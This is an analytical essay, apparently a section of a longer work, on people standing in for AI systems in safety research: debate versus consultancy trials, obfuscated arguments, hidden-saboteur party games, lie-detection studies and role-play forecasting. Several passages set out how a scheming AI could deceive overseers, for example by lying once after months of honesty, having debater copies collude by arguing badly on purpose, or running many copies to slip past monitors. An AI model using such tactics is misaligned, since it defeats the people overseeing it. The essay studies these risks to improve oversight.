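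Ethics committees rightly stop researchers from putting participants in real danger, so Wizard-of-Oz studies provide the weakest evidence about the most dangerous situations. A committee might approve a study in which a robot says it is afraid of the dark, but it would be much less likely to let researchers convince an engineer that an AI had escaped and was attacking hospitals. Participants who know that ethics committees exist can also guess that any such emergency is staged.

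Deception also reduces the number of people who can be studied. Booth and colleagues moved between the two dormitories to stay ahead of gossip, and still had to exclude about ten people who had heard of the study. The staff who would respond to an alignment failure at an AI company are a far smaller group than Harvard's undergraduates, and after one convincing hoax they might all assume the next alarm is a test, even if it is real. A company could reduce that risk by telling staff in advance that it will run unannounced drills and giving them a quick way to verify an alarm, but staff would then be more suspicious during the drill.

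The operators may need protection too. *Wizard of Awwws* draws attention to the psychological impact on researchers who secretly control robots in awkward, confrontational or unsettling experiments. Yudkowsky gave up the AI-box games partly because he disliked the person he became while losing them. A wizard who spends weeks lying to strangers while playing a rogue AI might have similar trouble, and could not justify the lying by saying that the other person knew it was a game.

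### When a language model can play the machine

The three robot experiments took place when few machines could hold a conversation. Porcheron and colleagues describe the method as a "sliding scale" that follows technology, with researchers simulating whatever is not quite available yet. Language models can now converse, so researchers no longer need to simulate that ability. To study how people respond to a deceptive chatbot, they can instruct a real model to deceive participants, as researchers did with two Claude models in 2024. The model can run many sessions at once without tiring, and the results concern an actual AI.

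Language models have also made the wizard's disguise easier in one respect, because fluent conversation no longer suggests that a person is behind the machine. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual roles by having a language model imitate a particular person in front of that person's friends and colleagues. They chose the model over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, though ten rounds are too few to rule out chance. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human in 73% of games. Slow replies are now the bigger giveaway, since people expect a machine to produce a whole page in the time a wizard needs for one sentence.

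A hidden person still has an advantage over a model when researchers need to stage a specific event. For instance, researchers studying how engineers respond to an AI that announces it has copied itself elsewhere could have a wizard send the announcement from a harmless system. They would then know exactly what each engineer had seen, which is harder to guarantee with a model that writes its own messages.

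Researchers can also now compare a wizard with an actual AI. *A Comparative Study of Human-operated and AI-driven Guidance* (Guo, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2025) did this with a teleoperated mobile robot that guided people. The dormitory experiment could be repeated with a wizard running the robot for half the participants and a model running it for the other half. If both groups opened the door equally often, researchers would have better grounds for trusting a wizard in experiments that are too dangerous to run with a model.

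## Experiments in which people argue for false answers

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell of OpenAI proposed a version of the Wizard-of-Oz study without the secrecy. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems that knew more than their supervisors. The models of 2019 could not argue in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested having people play every role until the models were good enough to take part. Findings about the supervisors would still apply after that, because "the algorithms may change; humans will not."

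They most wanted to test debate, which Irving and two colleagues had proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI. Two equally capable AIs would debate, and training would reward whichever one won over the human judge. This should teach an AI to tell the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it will produce skilled liars if lying is easier. The outcome depends partly on how well people judge debates, which experimenters can study without any AI.

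A person standing in for an AI debater has a simpler part than Adler had in his wargame, because they only have to try to win the argument, not imagine what a rogue AI would want. Irving and Askell still worried that people would play the part badly, since few experts have practice at lying. They had built a game in which two people see a picture of a cat or a dog, one of them lies about it, and each may show the judge a single pixel. In informal games, the honest player usually won. But a judge could expose the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that fast.

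An AI might not have this difficulty, so if honesty won only because the human liars were slow, the result would be falsely reassuring. Results in which honesty loses are easier to trust, for the same reason that a win by the AI in the AI-box games was stronger evidence than a loss.

### One question, argued two ways

Many of the later experiments used reading comprehension, because it is easy to make someone an expert on a story by letting them read it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, give an example from a science-fiction story in which an alien ship run by a machine carries off a group of people. The question is about the ship's main concern. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the false one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after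 them.

In a debate, the researchers assign one answer to each of two people who have read the story. Each debater opens by arguing for their answer, using short quotations as support. The debater with the false answer can quote the machine's plea that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and add that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The debaters then attack each other's cases. The honest debater can reply that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quote the machine saying that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The judge picks an answer or, in some versions, asks questions and calls for another round.

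In consultancy there is only one expert, who argues for the correct answer half the time and the false answer the other half. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a comparison for debate. The judge can ask the consultant who the ship's masters are, but a consultant arguing for bounty hunters has a strong incentive to leave out the line about questioning and examining, so the judge has to draw it out without knowing that it exists. Consultancy is also closer than debate to how people use AI today. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

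### Physics puzzles and obfuscated arguments

OpenAI ran early trials in the second half of 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* (2020). Their debaters argued about short, counterintuitive physics problems. One problem was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. But the debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

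Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and took advantage of vague words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which displaces more water once the air has gone, or the ice and air together, which do not. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

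The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent taken from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know how the argument has developed since, so it cannot adjust its definitions to suit. An AI can easily be copied this way but a person cannot, so the team suggested approximating the method by using pairs of debaters, one of whom would leave the room, or by rewinding the debate and relying on good faith. Even a skilled human debater is therefore an awkward stand-in for an AI in cross-examination.

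New rules did not fix every problem. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know that the argument must contain a mistake but neither knows where. In their simplest example, a mathematical test has shown that a very large number is not prime, but nobody can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value *X*, and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number.

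The physics versions divide a false answer into many plausible smaller claims. Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the judge has time to check ten. If nobody knows where to look, the chance of finding the mistake is

10 / 1,000 = 1%

The other 99% of the time, the argument looks like a sound one of the same length. The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones also grow long when an expert has to explain everything to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano tried to write out two honest arguments, and each had reached about 30 steps before it was half finished.

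The team could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They revised the rules whenever a debate went wrong instead of collecting statistics, so these trials do not show how often a judge would be fooled. But they are good evidence that the strategy exists and that a stronger AI could use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes theoretical work on forms of debate that would avoid the problem. One such protocol has a mathematical guarantee, but only for questions where small errors in the debaters' estimates do not change the answer.

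### When arguments did not help

Parrish's group began with a simpler test, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Fourteen professional writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for each answer they were given in at most 500 characters plus a few quotations. They earned a bonus of 10 cents when a judge chose a correct answer they had argued for, and 50 cents when a judge chose a false one. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to look at the story and the arguments. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for each correct answer.

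Some judges saw only the story, some saw the story with the writers' quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not. When the researchers surveyed 91 of the judges afterwards, nearly a quarter said they had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them.

The group then added a round of rebuttals, such as the reply about bounty hunters. The 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had five minutes for each decision and could abstain. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments still made no reliable difference.

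These judges could look at the story themselves, so an argument helped only if it was more useful than a few minutes of skimming. An AI's supervisor sometimes also has the evidence but too little time to read it. The experiments gave no reason to expect debate to help in that situation. They left open whether debate would help a supervisor who could not see the evidence.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

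Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and recruited people who were better at arguing for false answers. One of the researchers says in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the work, that they hired half of New York University's debating team. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates from that team, six were members of the research group, and one was a master's student with years of practice in Jewish legal argument. The participants took turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023.

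Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. A consultant had twice the space. Judges could ask questions and had no time limit, but each extra round cost them points. Pay was hourly and did not depend on results, so the incentive was a place on a leaderboard. A judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The formula punishes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, while one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3.

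Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers report that a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to 21 percentage points, so debate probably helped, but perhaps not by much. The interval is calculated as if the sessions were independent, but the same people judged many of them and several could concern the same story. The researchers also introduced consultancy only in June, by which time the mix of participants had changed.

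The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges would have scored better by reporting 50% immediately than by going through a typical consultancy. Consultants showed judges more of the story than debaters did (5.8% versus 3.5%), so judges seem to have benefited less from the amount of text than from having an opponent who could quote what the other side left out.

The researchers' analysis of the mistakes supports this. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract important evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked helpful evidence. These percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format. Still, more skilful dishonest consultants should hide more evidence and more skilful honest debaters should overlook less, so Michael and colleagues expected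 that as AI improved, judges would become less accurate in consultancies and more accurate in debates.

### Models take the debaters' place

The same experiment included 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4, a 2023 language model, took the expert's place. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage. The main reason was that GPT-4 was bad at arguing for false answers. Human consultants arguing for a false answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for a false answer than when it argued for a true one. It also quoted less than half as much of the story as humans did and kept repeating itself.

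Within a few months, other researchers had better results with models. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection and a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each turn, and the researchers had a model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. They trained human judges and selected 21 of 30, who made 953 test judgments. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, a ten-point gap that was almost the same as with human experts.

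Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy again, but it did not clearly beat having the judge answer alone. They warned that consultancy was probably easy to beat, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In all these experiments, either the judge was a model or the subject was unfamiliar to the judge. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them assess factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both groups were more accurate after debates, but those with mainstream views benefited more.

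In the most recent trial, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Their overall accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, a less encouraging result than the title suggests. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%.

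The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The rise within the debate group is unlikely to be due to chance, but that group also started lower. The 95% interval for the difference in final accuracy runs from about 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. A supervisor who is right 58% of the time is also a weak safeguard. Having groups of judges vote raised accuracy to 62–65%, but letting them discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

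| Who argued | What human judges could check | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations from the story | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4, Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations from the story | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from the story | 88% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues | Only what the AI wrote | 58% | 49% |

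### What the human debaters predicted

Debate experiments allow an unusually direct check on how well people stand in for AI systems, because researchers can keep the questions, the judges and the scoring, and change only who is arguing. If judges do equally well against people and against a model, and make the same kinds of mistake, the people were good stand-ins for that model on that task. Wargames about superintelligence don't allow this check, because nobody can rerun them with a real superintelligence as the AI player.

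When Michael and colleagues replaced the people with GPT-4, it deceived judges only a third as often, so the human results were a poor guide to GPT-4's performance. The human results better predicted the effect of making models more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that this made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, as Michael and colleagues had expected from the human experiment, although Khan's group tested the trend with a model as judge. Human judges also made similar mistakes in the two studies. In debates, the most common cause was a weak case from the honest side, usually because of badly chosen quotations. In consultancies, judges most often erred because they failed to get the crucial quotations out of a dishonest expert.

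This is one of the few cases in which people playing an AI correctly predicted something specific about later AIs. They probably succeeded because the human debaters were good at the one skill that mattered, selecting and presenting evidence from a text, and did not have to guess at an AI's aims. The human and AI debaters also had the same tools and faced the same kind of judge.

In an early OpenAI debate about computer science, a judge who had misunderstood the question picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the confusion. Irving and Askell concluded that judges should be able to ask questions, and Michael and colleagues reached the same view after pilot sessions. But when Khan and colleagues used AI models as debaters, judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the models or only read a finished transcript. Perhaps questions mattered less there because the evidence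 was a short story rather than a theory that the judge barely understood.

The studies differ in too many ways for the fall from 88% to 58% in the table to show that newer models are harder to judge. Carro's judges saw no verified quotations, many started out wrong, and each judged only one debate, whereas Khan's had weeks of practice. Khan and colleagues think verified evidence is essential, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the false answer is true. OpenAI's physics debates, which also lacked a hidden text to quote from, went badly with human debaters. The kind of evidence available may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model is arguing.

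Only one of these experiments, by Michael and colleagues, put people and a model through the same procedure, and its model is now more than three years old. Repeating it with a current model would be inexpensive. The repeat would need to assign judges at random to human or AI experts and, ideally, not tell them which kind they had.

The experts in these experiments also had only a narrow advantage. A debater who has read a story knows more than the judge but does not reason better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the possibility that a human judge could follow neither a sophisticated lie nor the truth. No human debater can play an AI that capable, though the obfuscated arguments give some idea of what such a debate might be like.

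### Lying on instruction

The people in these experiments lied because a researcher had assigned them the wrong answer to defend. Nobody would blame them for lying, and they gained at most a small bonus or a place on a leaderboard. A scheming AI would have its own reason to deceive and would choose when to do it.

How often the expert lies makes a large difference to the comparison between debate and consultancy. Human consultants with a false answer left judges right 60% of the time. For the overall figure to be 74%, judges must have been right in about 88% of the honest consultancies. If a consultant lies in a fraction *q* of cases and judges behave as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be

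88% × (1 − *q*) + 60% × *q*

At *q* = 1/2, this gives the 74% accuracy that Michael and colleagues measured. At *q* = 1/7, it gives 84%, the same as debate. If the consultant lies less often than one time in seven, a judge would do better on average with the consultant alone than with a debate.

A low average error would offer little reassurance about a scheming AI, which could answer honestly for months and then lie once about whether its successor is safe to release. It would also choose a question on which the lie was hard to catch, whereas the debaters had to defend whatever false answer they received. And the judges knew that the consultant was equally likely to lie or tell the truth. After months of good advice, a supervisor would probably be less suspicious, so the 60% may be too optimistic for a lie of this kind.

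Debate has a different weakness, because it depends on the two experts being rivals. The students on the leaderboard were rivals, but two copies of a scheming model might both try to make the same false answer win. The copy assigned the true answer could argue just badly enough to lose, and the debate would look ordinary to the judge. Researchers could test this with people by secretly paying both debaters when the false answer wins.

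Today's models may also resist lying. Khan and colleagues note that companies train them in ways that encourage honesty, and that debate might work less well with deceptive models. Carro's group required each debater to keep to its assigned position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreement. As with the Claude models that researchers told to push bad business decisions, the results show what a model can do but give little evidence of what it would do without such instructions.

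Training can reveal tactics that neither actors nor instructed models have thought of. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have missed a winning dishonest strategy or given up too early. According to Carro and colleagues, one group trained debaters in 2026 with a weaker model as judge. The judge became more accurate on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit its weaknesses. Another group found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method. These debaters learned what wins from thousands of verdicts, as a real AI would, but they had to argue every time, whereas players in the hidden-task games can also choose when to cheat.

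## People playing hidden saboteurs

Organisers study when people choose to cheat, and whether anyone notices, by giving them a secret aim and having others watch for signs of it.

### An evening of PartyArena

On the first night of the 2026 ControlConf, everyone who queued for PartyArena got a red wristband and a secret side task, such as convincing someone that one of the previous day's talks had never happened. Players earned points for completing tasks and for correctly reporting other players' suspicious behaviour, and lost points for false alarms. Transformer's account of how the game went comes from a single player who was losing.

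About ten players stood in a circle at the start, none keen to scheme first while the rest were watching. Then one suggested that they all collude. The reporter was relieved not to have to lie, and the whole group stacked hands and shouted "COLLUSION!" The player who suggested the pact turned out to have been secretly assigned to start it. The organisers had put collusion into the game, so the episode is weak evidence that schemers tend to collude. The other players' reaction is more interesting, because they joined in immediately even though they could earn points by reporting one another. They apparently found colluding less awkward than lying.

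The reporter's task was to take a selfie with employees of at least two different AI companies, which seemed impossible for a journalist. A mistaken report had already pushed the reporter's score below zero. In frustration, the reporter broke the rules by recruiting attendees who were not playing and would not bother to report anyone. The next task, to stick something on the back of a person from a particular nonprofit, failed when the reporter thumped the target's back and laughed.

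As the evening wore on, many players gave up and openly told one another their tasks. A few members of the original circle kept going and pulled far ahead, and one completed ten tasks without getting caught. The reporter put their success down to patience, which is plausible, since hardly anybody was still watching. Luck may have helped too. If each task had an 80% chance of going unnoticed, a player who attempted ten would get away with all of them about one time in nine:

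0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A company that wanted to train its reviewers with a game like this would need to change the scoring. Suppose a correct report earns *r* points and a false alarm costs *c*. Reporting someone then pays off on average only if the chance that they are guilty is above

*c* / (*r* + *c*)

When the reward and the penalty are equal, the threshold is 50%. That is reasonable at a party where every player is up to something, but nearly everything an AI agent does at a company is innocent. If one run in 1,000 involves sabotage, and a reviewer flags 90% of those runs and 1% of the innocent ones, the share of flagged runs that involve sabotage is

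(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

If a correct report earned as many points as a false alarm lost, this reviewer would do best never to report anything. Reporting would be worthwhile only if a correct report earned more than 11 times that.

### People and models in the same seat

Researchers have compared people and language models more systematically in hidden-role games. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, who kill somebody each night. By day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to expel a suspect. Mafia is essentially the same game with gangsters.

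In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) recruited 160 people and compared how a person and an AI agent performed in the same seat, alongside six human players. As werewolves, people won 66% of the time and the agent won 67%. The agent used a language model to propose several moves and a separately trained program to choose among them. An agent that relied on the language model alone won 54%. The margins on these figures are wide, at 6 to 8 points. The players knew who was an AI, which may have changed how they treated it.

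In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024), one person played with eight AI agents in each of 200 games. People won 59.4% of their games as werewolves, and the two types of agent won 65.0% and 62.6%. However, the human players often found the AI werewolves suspicious, for instance because they all voted for the same player. Werewolves also won less often than in games with only AI players.

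Avalon is a similar game in which a hidden evil team sabotages missions. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025), two people played the evil team against one person and three AI agents, and no one was told that AIs were involved. The good side won 10 of 15 games with agents called GRAIL and 4 of 15 with OpenAI's o4-mini. GRAIL combines a language model with a separate calculation of who could be evil, given the votes and the missions that failed. If two of five players are saboteurs, and a mission by Alice and Bob fails and then one by Carol and Dave fails, the fifth player, Eve, must be innocent. Some smaller reasoning models got this puzzle wrong.

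Rahimirad's group concluded that people were better deceivers than models, because GRAIL identified suspects with less confidence when the evil players were human. The win rates only partly support this conclusion. Human evil teams beat GRAIL in 33% of games, compared with 10% for o4-mini, 30% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55% for ReCon, a way of prompting a model to consider other players' perspectives. This comparison is rough, since each figure comes from only 15 or 20 games and the good side included a human only in games against human evil teams.

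Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, reached the opposite conclusion about Mafia. They had a model read transcripts of 35 games among GPT-4o agents and 28 among people. It named at least one of the two mafia members in 52% of its readings of the GPT-4o games and 59% of its readings of the human games. Random guesses would have succeeded 38% and 40% of the time, respectively, so part of the gap comes from the number of players. If there were no real difference, a gap this size would still arise by chance more than a third of the time. The GPT-4o agents wrote 110 words per message and the people wrote six, which makes it hard to attribute any difference to skill at lying.

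| Game | Opponents or detector | People as deceivers | Models as deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, Xu and colleagues | Mostly people | Won 66% | Won 67% with the added program, 54% without |
| Werewolf, *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* | Mostly or entirely AIs | Won 59% | Won 63% and 65% |
| Avalon, Rahimirad and colleagues | GRAIL agents, plus one person when the deceivers were human | Won 33% | Won 10% to 55% |
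| Mafia, Kao and colleagues | A model reading the transcript | Detected in 59% of readings | Detected in 52% of readings |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Ordinary people were fair stand-ins for models of that period when estimating how often a hidden deceiver would win a parlour game. They were less useful for predicting how a model would play, since people do not usually write 110-word messages.

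Such differences can reveal that a player is a machine. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) added one small model to each of 21 Mafia games among people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which. It won about as often as they did. Afterwards, 59.6% of answers correctly identified it, compared with about 15% expected from blind guessing. People were therefore fairly good at recognizing the machine, though Eckhaus and colleagues consider the result a sign that they struggled. Recognizing a machine is also a different skill from noticing that it is lying.

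### Which chatbot is lying?

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual arrangement by testing how well people could detect a lying chatbot. Visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective questioning two chatbots about an incident, such as the misuse of an email account. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and were told to persuade the detective to shut off the other. One was also told to tell the truth, while the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions. They identified the deceptive one in 235 of 415 completed sessions (56.6%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 61%), slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

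Many players tried to expose the liar by asking factual questions. In 65% of sessions, they asked both chatbots similar questions, but this made no clear difference to their accuracy. In 37%, they accused a chatbot directly, and these players were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. The difference could be chance, or an accusation may give a liar the opportunity to deny it convincingly. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average.

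The way the chatbots answered gave more useful clues. The deceptive one asked questions back three times as often, hedged in 30% of its answers compared with 17%, and wrote slightly less. A simple statistical rule based on these differences and the use of ellipses identified the deceptive chatbot 75.6% of the time.

The comparison is unfair to the players, because the researchers fitted the rule to sessions in which they knew who was lying, and the players had no such practice. A cruder rule, which always suspected the chatbot that used fewer words, was right 60.8% of the time. Chance could explain the difference between that and the players' result. The researchers devised this rule, like the first, after the festival.

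People are about as bad at spotting human liars, with a usual accuracy of about 54% according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 74.4% for computer programs trained to detect lies. The gap at the festival is therefore not new and does not show that lies by AI are unusually hard for people to spot.

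The players' tactics would make more sense with a human suspect, who may forget parts of an invented alibi or flinch at an accusation. A chatbot can reread everything it has said and has no face to watch. But the players missed that the chatbot dodged questions, as dishonest human debaters did in OpenAI's physics trials. A reviewer who had practised on human stand-ins might have learned to watch for evasion, and that practice would probably help more than experience of reading nervous faces.

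Such practice could teach only so much. In Pfründer's experiment, people and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrote short accounts to fool a trained lie detector and saw its verdict after each attempt. People made true accounts look false 52% of the time, while Llama did so only 4% of the time. Llama made lies look true 91% of the time, compared with 53% for people. It tended to make generic changes that the detector associated with truth, whereas people made targeted use of the signs of lying. A model's lies might therefore lack the signs that a reviewer had learned from human lies. The reviewer might find their absence suspicious, or might not suspect the lies at all.

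A rule learned from one model may also fail on another or flag honest behaviour as deceptive. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 150 Werewolf games among 12 models and found that werewolves expressed both more certainty and more uncertainty than villagers. They did not check which statements were lies, and werewolves know things that villagers do not, so the differences may come from the role rather than lying. An honest AI asked about something it did not know might hedge as much as a dishonest one.

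### Tired players and tireless copies

Professional testers have more reason to persist than party guests, and evaluators such as METR have used experts in this role. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that a misaligned agent could exploit.

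PartyArena's players took part for fun, and many stopped when they no longer enjoyed it. They also had to face each other at the next morning's talks, which would discourage very unpleasant deceptions. A model pursuing a task has neither of these reasons to hold back, and it won't give itself away by laughing. If a company's reviewers catch every human volunteer, they may have succeeded only because the volunteers were nervous or bored, and they might still miss a model.

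People, however, can plan silently, which makes them harder to catch than current models in one respect. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that current AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, partly because they leave evidence in this written reasoning. A human stand-in could therefore make today's models look stealthier than they are, though future models may not leave such a record.

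Human monitors get tired, and engineers reading AI logs may too. This fatigue is less relevant to companies that use AI monitors, which do not tire but may have blind spots that no party game would reveal.

Numbers are the other large difference. The pact at PartyArena dissolved as soon as the players scattered, whereas METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated for several days on a shared message board. A model can also run as many copies, each of which might attempt sabotage. With 100 copies and a 1% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is

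1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A player caught at PartyArena lost the points for that task, and nobody learned much about the other players. Copies of one model share the same training, so a developer that catches one has good reason to suspect the rest. Adding copies therefore raises both the chance that one succeeds and the chance that one exposes the whole group. A game in which every saboteur is a different person cannot show which effect would be larger.

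## What other fields show about role-play as a forecast

When role-players simulate a conflict between people, researchers can compare their decision with the real one, which they can't do for wargames about superintelligence. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong made this comparison for pay disputes, a takeover battle and a sit-in at a museum.

### Scoring role-play against real decisions

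*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tested three ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. It used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. In one, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given junior doctors. All participants received a description of the conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the one actually made.

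The role-players, mostly university students, each read about their role before reading about the conflict. They then met in groups and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Each group in the nurses' dispute had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, who had to step in if the two sides had not agreed within 30 minutes. Other participants, also mostly students, read about a conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also wrote to 558 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Of these, 21 sent predictions.

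On average across the six conflicts, 64% of the role-playing groups' decisions matched the actual decision, compared with 37% of the game theorists' predictions and 28% of the unaided judges'. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time.

Two commentaries on the study suggested that other types of conflict might suit game theorists better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast. It also left out one of the original six, in which the opposing sides never met.

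| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners divide revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker proposes a joint scheme to a supermarket chain | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
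| Managers decide whether to buy new steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts. If role-play and game theory were equally accurate, so that each was as likely as the other to come out ahead in any one conflict, role-play would win all eight only about 0.4% of the time:

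(1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.004

Green combined the groups' decisions into a single forecast for each conflict, and seven of the eight forecasts were right. He and Armstrong asked 77 people, including business academics and conflict managers, how accurate they expected each method to be, and the median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-playing novices.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from two researchers who favoured role-play. Armstrong and his colleagues had collected 119 of the 158 role-play results in the 2002 study. Armstrong then defended the study in the same journal and disclosed that he had told Green in advance, with the editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to reviewers.

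Some reviewers had complained that there were too few participants, and Armstrong considered whether the researchers might have unintentionally led participants towards the expected result. Researchers might also have picked conflicts with surprising endings, which would be unfair to anyone using ordinary judgement. Armstrong (2002) checked this in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* by comparing the three conflicts that were easiest to judge with the three that were hardest. Role-play cut the error rate by about half in both sets. This is a reasonable answer, although with three conflicts in each set only a large bias would have shown up.

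The football dispute is better evidence against a hidden bias. Its outcome was still unknown when Armstrong ran the role-plays, so nobody running the sessions could have steered the players towards it. Six of the ten groups ended in a strike, as the real dispute later did. Armstrong had predicted the strike in a newspaper in July 1982.

*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a student's summary of a commentary by George Wright, reports two other criticisms. Bolton argued that designing a good role-play already requires knowledge of game theory. Wright thought that people have useful experience of conflict but may see its relevance only once a role-play has drawn them in. Wright's suggestion would explain Green's results rather than undermine them. In his reply, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green said it would be valuable for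 advocates of game theory to repeat the research. Such a study would do more to settle the matter than further experiments by Green or Armstrong.

### Acting a part and imagining it

People often advise negotiators to imagine themselves in the other side's position. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 younger students to forecast nine conflicts this way. The naval students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31% of the time and the younger students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. Role-play's accuracy seems to come from players reacting to one another.

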